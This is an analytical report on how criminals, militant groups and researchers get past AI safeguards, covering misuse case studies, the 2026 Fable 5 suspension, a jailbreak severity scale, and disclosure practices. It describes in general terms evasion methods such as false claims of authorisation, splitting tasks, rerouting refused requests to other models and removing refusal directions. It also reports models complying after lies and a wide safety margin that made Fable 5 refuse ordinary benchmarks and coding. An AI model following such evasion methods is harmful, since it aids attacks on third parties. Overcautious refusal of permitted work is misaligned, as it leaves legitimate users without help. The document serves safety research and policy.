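| Automated intrusion toolkit | Little or none | Several break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia |
| Attacks on Brazilian websites | Refused some requests and accepted others | About 1.9 million password guesses, none successful |
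| Unpaid access to video services and live cameras | None described | Obtained recordings, failed to take over a server |

Talos concludes that the safeguards gave little protection. The table is slightly more favourable to them, since the model resisted in four of the seven cases. In other logs, models often asked inexperienced users for proof of authorisation before they would test a company's systems. But models tended to resist late or comply in the end. The operator of the traffic-flooding tool already had a basic version when the model began to object, but then had to argue for each repair.

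In the email case, the model first called the plan "phishing-adjacent". It withdrew its objection after the operator claimed that the recipients had once been users of the same site. It also gave an innocent explanation for database names that suggested they had not been. Talos found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the site had collected users' address books and sent invitations to people who had never signed up.

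Refusal tests such as AdvBench would miss this failure, because most of these requests would have been acceptable if the user had been telling the truth. A model can't tell from text alone who owns a server. More training on openly harmful requests would not solve this, but identity checks like those in Anthropic's verification programme for security work might. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are in a difficult position because they also have to support people whose job is to find security flaws.

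The study describes individual cases and gives no refusal rate, so its "most of the time" can't be compared with an attack success rate. The sample also over-represents careless people, because a criminal who protects their logs would never appear in it. More careful criminals may use more sophisticated jailbreaks, or they may find that a plain lie works for them too. The researchers also couldn't always tell who was a criminal. One very productive user appeared to be an honest researcher working within the rules of a company's reward programme.

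### The user's own skill

Talos found that the users' skill largely determined what they got from AI. The operator of the traffic-flooding tool understood little of the code and relied on an increasingly reluctant model to fix it. The email operator knew a lot about delivering bulk mail but left the programming to AI, which spent much of its time fixing its own mistakes. The emails also kept failing a standard authenticity check, and Gmail began limiting how many it accepted. The most skilled users built systems that could carry out an intrusion unattended or find previously unknown software flaws one after another.

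Anthropic's researchers came to a different conclusion in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 according to the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared).

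The two findings are compatible. Talos judged the quality of what people built, while Anthropic's score also counts clear malicious intent and potential damage, and a novice can score highly on both of those. A novice may therefore be more dangerous with AI than without it and still be unable to repair a tool when it breaks. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in its grading would tend to weaken the correlation.

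Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Most users wanted help with preparation. About 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The researchers classified what users did, not how users got past refusals, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

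### Accounts that companies banned

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and says they are not typical. Only one case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it was illicit distillation (using a model's outputs to train another model). The report therefore shows little about how Anthropic's strongest safeguards perform against real criminals.

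An Iranian user with free accounts was building spyware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused about nine out of ten openly malicious requests. If each such request had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, someone who made ten of them would get at least one through about 65% of the time. The user also divided the work into ordinary web-development tasks, and Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently against this. The user built and tested the tools with Claude but did not use Claude to run live operations.

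A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but others got through because the group hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that it could run offline without Claude.

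In other cases the safeguards worked, and the user turned to another model. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

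Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for a newer version of the rerouting, which the developer had described to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals. This lie resembles those in the Talos logs, but it helped someone avoid Claude's safeguards altogether.

Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists in either case intended harm. The bird flu case suggests that classifiers can limit the quality of the help someone gets even when they don't stop the project.

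These cases also show some of the ways companies catch misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. In the grant case, the request that the classifier blocked prompted the investigation. An investigation of Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic began with a tip from an outside research group. In that case, Claude had refused to name real people as militants, and the user had the stories cite anonymous sources instead.

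Much of what companies describe as evading their controls does not involve safety training. Users in unsupported countries disguised their location, and several criminal groups ran Claude on access keys stolen from paying customers. Some misuse requires no evasion, because a model has no reason to refuse a request such as improving the English of a friendly message. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that sounded more engaging and more like a native speaker's.

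A company also sees only what happens on its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people it banned were increasingly using several models. One influence operation, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. A company may therefore count a refusal as a success when the user only moved to another company's model.

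### Boko Haram's training in jailbreaking

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had learned to jailbreak chatbots. The reports all go back to a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives the study's title as *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* and its publication date as July 10.

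HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group in northeast Nigeria. The interviewees named six AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Members of one faction said that foreign jihadists ran repeated training sessions for selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, supplying laptops and teaching prompting and jailbreaking. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander describes dozens of members sitting around a large screen at one session.

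The interviewees said that the chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attacks, but that trained users could get round these refusals by asking the foreign trainers for help or changing accounts. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," one former commander said. Both main factions reportedly set up special units to question the AI systems and pass the answers to commanders.

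Interviews can reach people whose chat logs were never exposed and whom no company has publicly identified. But the evidence is less direct, because it relies on memory and nobody has matched the accounts to particular conversations. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so some of what former members described may be second-hand. Interviewees may also have mistaken general information for something the chatbot was supposed to withhold.

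Still, both factions described AI training through different foreign contacts, so it is less likely that one person invented the story. The study is good evidence that the group organised its use of AI and regarded refusals as a manageable problem, but much weaker evidence about how often the jailbreaks worked. Juelich did not test whether the same methods would defeat current safeguards.

### Linking a prompt to harm

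Investigators can often document a theft carried out with AI, because a coding assistant that runs the commands also leaves a record of them. In 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude in a campaign against 42 European political organisations, media outlets and related bodies, and Anthropic found that the activist had broken into at least 14 of them. Such a record shows what the model did, but the published account does not identify which request Claude should have refused or how the activist got past the safeguards.

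Other records document harm without showing that AI contributed to it. One person in the Talos study secretly installed cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers. The operation had 582 connected machines at its peak, and payments reached the person's account. This person used AI constantly to manage servers, but the recovered conversations do not show AI being used to build or install the mining software.

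Whether a model made someone more capable is even harder to establish, because that requires estimating what the person would have managed without it. Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations in its report relied on a wholly new technique, and that AI mainly let fewer people do more work in less time. Juelich's interviewees credited AI with more powerful explosives and better use of small units, but HSToday reports that the study did not measure the improvement and does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

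### Altered open-weight models

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training and share the result. This used to take time and expertise, but WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that it has recently become much easier and more popular. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reported that university researchers and FAR.AI had tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that the built-in safeguards of all 21 could be defeated.

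Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, counted thousands of such altered models on sharing sites, with millions of downloads in total. Orr's company, Alice, sells AI safety services and so benefits if the problem looks large. The download count also doesn't measure misuse, because the same person may download a model many times, and people have harmless reasons for wanting a model that never refuses, such as writing violent fiction or studying how refusal works.

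Nobody appears to have measured what share of misuse involves altered models. When someone runs a model on their own computer, its developer receives no logs and has no account to ban. Axios reports that the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, but the study drew on logs from commercial coding assistants, so it would have missed most people who worked entirely offline.

In the clearest individual case, a Spanish-speaking criminal who attacked Telegram apps spent a long time trying to persuade a commercial model to continue helping, then switched to an "uncensored" one that did the work quickly. The first model's refusal delayed the criminal but did not prevent the attacks, which exposed user records and the details of several hundred digital wallets. The published account doesn't identify the second model, so it may have been an altered open-weight model or one that never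 had much safety training.

Local models can also make a company's ban less effective. Anthropic found that someone had used Claude to help design a surveillance system for Mali's mobile networks. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the account stopped further design work but left the system running. Nothing in Anthropic's description of the case suggests that anyone had removed those models' safety training.

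None of these cases shows a criminal deriving a steering vector or using any other method from the published research on activation steering. People using a hosted model could not have done so, since they had no access to its internal state, and a false claim of permission was usually enough to get its help. The closest connection is the altered models that Orr counted, whose makers had used "abliteration". This technique grew out of research by Arditi and co-workers on the refusal direction, and it typically removes that direction from the model permanently. A criminal who downloads an abliterated model can benefit from that research without having heard of it, and their prompts would not show the connection.

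## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline for almost three weeks. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed way to settle the question. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that depends heavily on what other tools can already do.

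### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
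| June 26 | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the directive was the first known US use of these controls against a particular leading AI model. It also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company cut off Americans too.

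The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, tracked whether the model was still available with a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. Fable 5 last replied just before 9:58 p.m., and a minute later the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check for indirect use of Claude as well as direct logins. A sales platform or coding tool might send requests to Fable 5 automatically, and a foreign employee who used that tool could put the company in breach of the controls. Software that switched to the newest model by default carried the same risk.

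Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, the less restricted model, four days before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. These organisations were a known group of users, which suggests that officials cared about who was using a model as well as how strong its safeguards were.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials cited national security and attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", a phrase that CNAS quotes. According to CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and the Commerce Department issued the directive when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable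 access.

In a June 12 statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak." The company understood that officials had received one potential jailbreak, and said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

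The accounts conflict on the number of jailbreaks but could otherwise both be true. Officials may have raised the problem with Anthropic in conversation and then sent a letter without details. A company can also fail to fix a flaw quickly because it has too little information or because it thinks the flaw is unimportant.

By June 30 Anthropic had tested at least eight less capable models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, and many could find the same vulnerabilities. One of those was Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout the suspension. If these results are right, taking Fable 5 offline did almost nothing to stop an attacker from getting the help described in the report.

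Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but the published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Fable 5 can find harder flaws than the weaker models can, and the comparison does not show whether the technique would also have worked on those. A more direct test would apply the technique to software containing flaws that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 can find, and Anthropic does not describe such a test.

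The exploit code also makes Anthropic's description of the behaviour as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" a little generous. In July the company listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The demonstration is at the mild end of that category, though, since eight weaker models can write it and penetration testers regularly write such code.

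Anthropic had an interest in finding the jailbreak minor, since it was losing sales of its newest model and risked losing its reputation for strong safeguards. Amazon's interests were mixed, but it sells access to Claude through its cloud service, which gave it a reason not to exaggerate the jailbreak's severity. The government had a reason to defend its unprecedented decision, and none of these accounts includes the government's technical assessment.

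Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure, not to the government having such a power in principle. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that two days before the directive, the company had published a policy framework calling for government authority to block risky models. After the suspension, it asked for a "durable, transparent process" with the same rules for all leading developers.

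### What outsiders confirmed

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so it had no evident reason to flatter the company. However, its opinion is available here only through Anthropic's paraphrase, and it concerns the safeguards in general, so it does not confirm that the Amazon technique was harmless or that eight other models could match the results.

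Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security professionals, goes further and credits CAISI with verifying how well the new classifier blocks the technique. Anthropic's wording does not support that. The article also says that Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, talked on a podcast about reviewing parts of the Amazon report. It seems to count her among those who share Anthropic's view but does not give her findings.

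The tests of Fable 5 by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI are only indirectly relevant to the dispute, because neither shows what the Amazon technique could do.

The public evidence on the disputed point therefore comes from Anthropic itself. It still has some value because the other models were available to outsiders. Amazon and the government both had the report, so they could have repeated the comparison and easily exposed a false claim.

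### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% block rate applies to one known technique, so it may not hold for variations that an attacker might invent in response. An attacker could also keep trying. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries. However, the company's monitoring might notice the repeated attempts, and the answer the attacker obtained might be useless.

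The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how often, so outsiders cannot compare the added protection with the inconvenience. Such errors are partly deliberate, because Anthropic blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It had already made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

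Anthropic believes the Amazon technique got through the safety margin but did not reach the dangerous requests behind it. If so, the breach was minor, and the fix mostly restricts work that Anthropic considers low-risk, which hinders programmers doing similar work honestly.

The wide margin caused problems even before the suspension. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published while Fable 5 was offline, reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. The Resilient Cyber article reported that its author was also switched to Opus 4.8 after asking the relaunched Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks.

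### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It borrows the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws from 0 to 10. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
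|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
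| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

A jailbreak that produces first-rate attack tools would score high for capability gain, which concerns skill in hacking. It would still score low for ease of weaponization if only someone expert in using language models could operate it. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still needs the expertise to tell good results from bad.

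Reviewers start with capability gain. If it is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0 (informational), no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, they add the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were four times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one (CJS-1).

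Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result, if no quick fix exists, or if attackers could combine it with another known weakness.

Adding the scores can give two jailbreaks the same rating even when one is far more useful to an attacker. In a hypothetical example, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each other axis gets 7 points, as does one that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each other axis. Reviewers can raise the first rating but can't lower the second, so the scale will tend to overstate the importance of widely known jailbreaks that achieve little.

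The rule about zero capability gain prevents the worst of this, and it favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If weaker models can do everything in the Amazon report, the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain and is rated CJS-0. The rule is sensible, since blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But reviewers still have to decide whether to score what the reporter demonstrated or the most that the technique could produce. For the Amazon report, that choice could determine whether the rating is CJS-0 or much higher.

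### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the importance of timing with an example in which someone jailbreaks an imaginary AI model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Log4Shell is a critical flaw in Log4j, logging software that a vast number of Java programs use, and it became public in December 2021.

Two of the three versions of the example take place in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The third takes place today, when every scanner detects it. Applying the draft's rules gives the following comparison:

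| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Can other tools find the flaw? | No | Yes |
| Capability gain | High | Zero |
| Breadth, if the technique finds only this flaw | Zero | Not scored |
| Ease and discoverability | Depend on the technique | Not scored |
| Outcome | A serious finding, which reviewers may raise further | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in each case, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed. IT Brief New Zealand summarises the difference as a major increase in value to attackers before disclosure and none now. A zero means that the jailbroken model adds nothing to what an attacker could already do. The flaw itself can still cause harm, because an attacker can use it against a computer running the old software.

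The example also shows why reviewers need the power to raise a rating. A technique that finds one flaw scores zero for breadth, which lowers its total. But one undisclosed flaw in software as widely used as Log4j could endanger a huge number of systems, and Anthropic lists a nearly identical situation as a reason to raise the level.

Fable 5's classifiers depend on a similar comparison. Anthropic wants them to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to be more permissive about flaws that those models can find. But a request to check some code looks the same whether the code contains an easy flaw, an obscure one or none, which helps explain why the classifiers block so much honest work.

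Measuring a jailbreak against available tools creates another problem when several companies release equally capable models. If one of the models has weak safeguards, jailbreaks of all the others score lower. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found weak safeguards in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lower scores would correctly describe the extra danger from one more jailbreak, but they would also let each company excuse its own weaknesses by pointing to another's, while the total help available to attackers kept growing.

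### Other criteria and other judges

CNAS published its own criteria on June 26, before Anthropic had released its scale. They overlap considerably:

| CNAS | Nearest axis in the CJS scale | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocks | Capability gain | CNAS asks how dangerous the content is as well as whether people can already get it |
| Universality | Breadth | CNAS includes subjects outside cybersecurity, such as biological weapons |
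| Diffusion | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization | CNAS asks how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique |
| Depth | None | CNAS asks whether it works for one reply, a conversation or a long agentic task |

Depth is the most useful addition. The CJS scale could capture some of it under capability gain or ease of weaponization, but reviewers might overlook it without a separate question. However, CNAS provides no numbers and no rule for combining its four criteria, so two officials could agree on all of them and still recommend different responses.

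The Resilient Cyber article also objects that the CJS scale leaves out where a model is in use. The same jailbreak poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in a model that controls a company's working systems. The article points to CVSS, whose basic scores also ignored context. Many organisations used those scores to decide which flaws to repair first, but research cited in the article found this no better than choosing at random. US federal policy has since moved to a method that considers context.

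The author also doubts that companies should maintain the scale by which others judge their models, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation, but the Amazon dispute illustrates the problem, since Anthropic chose the models for comparison, ran the tests and announced the result. AI Frontiers reports that AI companies also contest the severity of jailbreaks that even well-established outside researchers send them.

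The industry has continued working on a common standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The rating is based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised CJS scale. The Forum is broader than one company, but its members would still be rating their own products.

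### A procedure for the next jailbreak

CNAS wants the government to take a larger role in assessing jailbreaks. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, meet model developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for handling reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each technique and its variants, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide when public disclosure is safe.

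Such a process would have addressed both main uncertainties about the Amazon report. Tests on other models would have checked Anthropic's comparison, and tests of variants would have shown whether the technique could reach Fable 5's more dangerous abilities. Government testers would have had their own biases, but they would not have been losing sales during the testing.

CNAS also wants the response to match the severity. The mildest option is for the developer to patch the jailbreak. Stronger options are to overhaul the safeguards, limit access to users whose identity the company has verified, or end public access. The government can also help likely targets strengthen their defences. In June, a restriction on foreign nationals became a complete shutdown because there were no identity checks. Being able to verify users would have given the government a less drastic option.

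The government had a reasonable case for the suspension. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. When a credible source reports a way past those safeguards, officials can't know on the first day how far it goes. A pause of a few days would do much less harm than a wave of serious attacks. This argument is weaker for a suspension that lasted almost three weeks, and it doesn't explain why the letter left out the details that Anthropic needed to investigate.

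If the existence of a jailbreak were enough to take a model offline, no capable model could stay online. CNAS considers all models fundamentally vulnerable, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. The Resilient Cyber article cites a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Officials therefore need some measure of a jailbreak's severity, and it has to include the comparison with existing tools.

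A single incident can't show how often governments would overreact or react too late. It's also unclear from the timing of the restoration who was right about this one. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had improved the classifier, which could mean that the problem was serious and the company fixed it, or that it was minor and officials had misjudged it. None of the accounts describes a real attack using the technique, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days.

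Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It says it will begin deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Anthropic still makes that judgement itself, and these commitments are voluntary.

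## How researchers and companies disclose what they find

Anyone who finds a weakness in a model's safeguards has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Academic researchers normally publish enough for others to repeat their work, while companies that pay for jailbreaks usually require the finder to keep them confidential. Decades ago, the software industry settled on a compromise between openness and secrecy, but AI companies apply only parts of it to jailbreaks.

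### What authors of steering papers release

Papers on steering often include a short statement about possible misuse. Four recent papers handle the problem differently, but four is too few to show what most authors do.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, warns that someone could apply a safety direction with the opposite sign, which may make a model less safe. Morise, who works for the Japanese company Ricoh, had built steering vectors that improved Llama 3.1 8B's safety scores on jailbreak prompts. Morise published scores only for the protective direction, so the warning is a prediction, but a reasonable one, since Li and colleagues found that reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on attack success. Morise removed potentially harmful passages from an example of the model's output and recommends that practical systems also check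 what the model writes.

Goyal and Daumé III withheld more. They shared the code and data needed to repeat their study, but not the steering parameters that could weaken the safeguards of deployed models. They also reported safety scores only in aggregate and printed no harmful answers. The models and methods they studied were already public, but they thought releasing finished steering vectors could still make misuse easier. Other researchers can check the findings by running the code, although a determined person could presumably use it to recreate the missing parameters.

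*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a control called system prompt strength. It compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens under a chosen system prompt with its scores under a standard one, then exaggerates the difference so that the model follows the chosen prompt more closely. When the researchers told Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate a weak student, it still answered 91% of school maths problems correctly without the control, but only 11% with the control at the highest setting used in the main tests. The control can also make restrictions more effective. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to discuss only one subject, it refused 18% of off-topic questions without the control and 61% with it, but wrongful refusals of questions on the permitted subject also rose from 1% to 27%.

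Dong and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the method to get harmful answers or bypass safeguards. They see the risk as limited because the user has to state the desired behaviour in the system prompt, so the method amplifies an instruction rather than discovering a new attack. They say it works alongside input and output filters, and they recommend content filtering and access controls for public products. But malicious system prompts are easy to write, and Herbster and colleagues found that one could greatly reduce a model's honesty even without amplification. None of Dong and colleagues' five benchmarks measures compliance with harmful requests, so the size of the risk is unknown.

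Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, choose a steering direction by analysing the shape of the internal states that different requests produce. They present the work as a way to improve refusal, and warn that others could adapt such methods to weaken safeguards. In their own test on 104 harmful requests, steering increased the number of unsafe answers from 53 to 72 according to one judge model, and from one to three according to another. They treat these increases as evidence that the method changes behaviour. They published the method in full, and recommend independent monitoring and tests with several judges before anyone uses it in a real product.

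External safeguards like these do little against someone who reverses a published vector on their own copy of an open-weight model, because that person can leave out the filter. System prompt strength raises a similar problem because it requires access to the model's token scores, and Dong and colleagues tested it only on open-weight models. Among these researchers, only Goyal and Daumé III took a precaution that could hinder such a person.

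Goyal and Daumé III call their approach responsible disclosure. In computer security, that term usually means telling a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it. None of the four misuse statements mentions contacting the models' developers. Contacting them might not have achieved much, because the developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, though it could use the warning when training its next model.

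### Describing a jailbreak without releasing it

Deciding what to disclose is more urgent with a universal jailbreak, because people can use it on hosted models immediately. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, found one that worked on models from several companies. In September 2026 Barton-Cooper published the test results and a general description, but withheld the prompt.

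Barton-Cooper published mainly because developers and the public needed to know that combinations of old techniques still worked. Other researchers had already documented each technique, so Barton-Cooper thought a general description would give attackers little new help. The dangerous part was the reusable prompt, which Barton-Cooper shared only with the affected developers who could be reached. AI safety institutes and affected companies can ask for a fuller account.

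Barton-Cooper remained unsure how much detail was safe to publish. Naming the models that failed pressures their developers, but it also shows attackers which models to try. Waiting longer might not have solved the problem. In the year since Barton-Cooper had begun contacting developers, some had fixed the weakness, but others had released new models without fixing it.

Developers make similar decisions about weaknesses they discover themselves. In April 2024, after briefing other developers in confidence, Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, about a weakness in its own models and those of other companies. Anthropic said it published because the weakness was hard to fix and it wanted more researchers to work on a solution. It also expected others to discover the weakness soon, and did not think the models of the time posed catastrophic risks. The last reason is weaker now that Anthropic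 considers biological and cyber misuse serious enough to need special classifiers.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells a company about a flaw in its software, and the company confirms the flaw and prepares a fix. The two also agree on an embargo, a period during which neither will publish the details. AI Frontiers describes embargoes of a few months, during which researchers could still warn other affected parties in private. A deadline gives the company time to protect its customers, but also stops it from keeping the flaw secret by ignoring the report.

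When a flaw affects products from many companies, a neutral coordinator can manage disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988. It receives a report, works with the affected companies on fixes, arranges the embargo and then publishes an advisory. No single company controls the finding or can suppress it indefinitely.

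AI companies use much of this system for ordinary software flaws. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules in good faith. It says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, so that publication does not harm its customers or others. The terms of its general bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, express the same position.

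Under the 2025 policy, researchers must nevertheless wait for written notice from Anthropic before they disclose anything, and the policy sets no deadline for that notice. A researcher whose report stalls therefore has less leverage than one whose embargo ends on a fixed date.

Jailbreaks mostly fall outside these arrangements. OpenAI can assign a CVE identifier, a public reference number for a specific flaw, to flaws in its products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's 2025 policy also excludes adversarial testing of models, though the company invites people to report jailbreaks by email with enough detail to reproduce them.

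### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks that draw out dangerous biological information, through OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Anthropic also launched a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the June suspension. The main terms are:

| Programme | Who can submit | Top reward | Can the finder publish? |
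|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Must sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's permission, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone | None | Yes, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that would get answers to all five of its biology questions without triggering moderation. Its confidentiality agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI made the programme continuous and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

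Anthropic gives participants in its biology programme free access to a model with the same classifiers as its most advanced public model. Participants may tell others that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards or the names of other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish whatever they submit, so it can describe a jailbreak to the public even when the person who found it can't.

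The cyber programme has much looser terms. According to AI Frontiers, researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. But the programme doesn't pay them and covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

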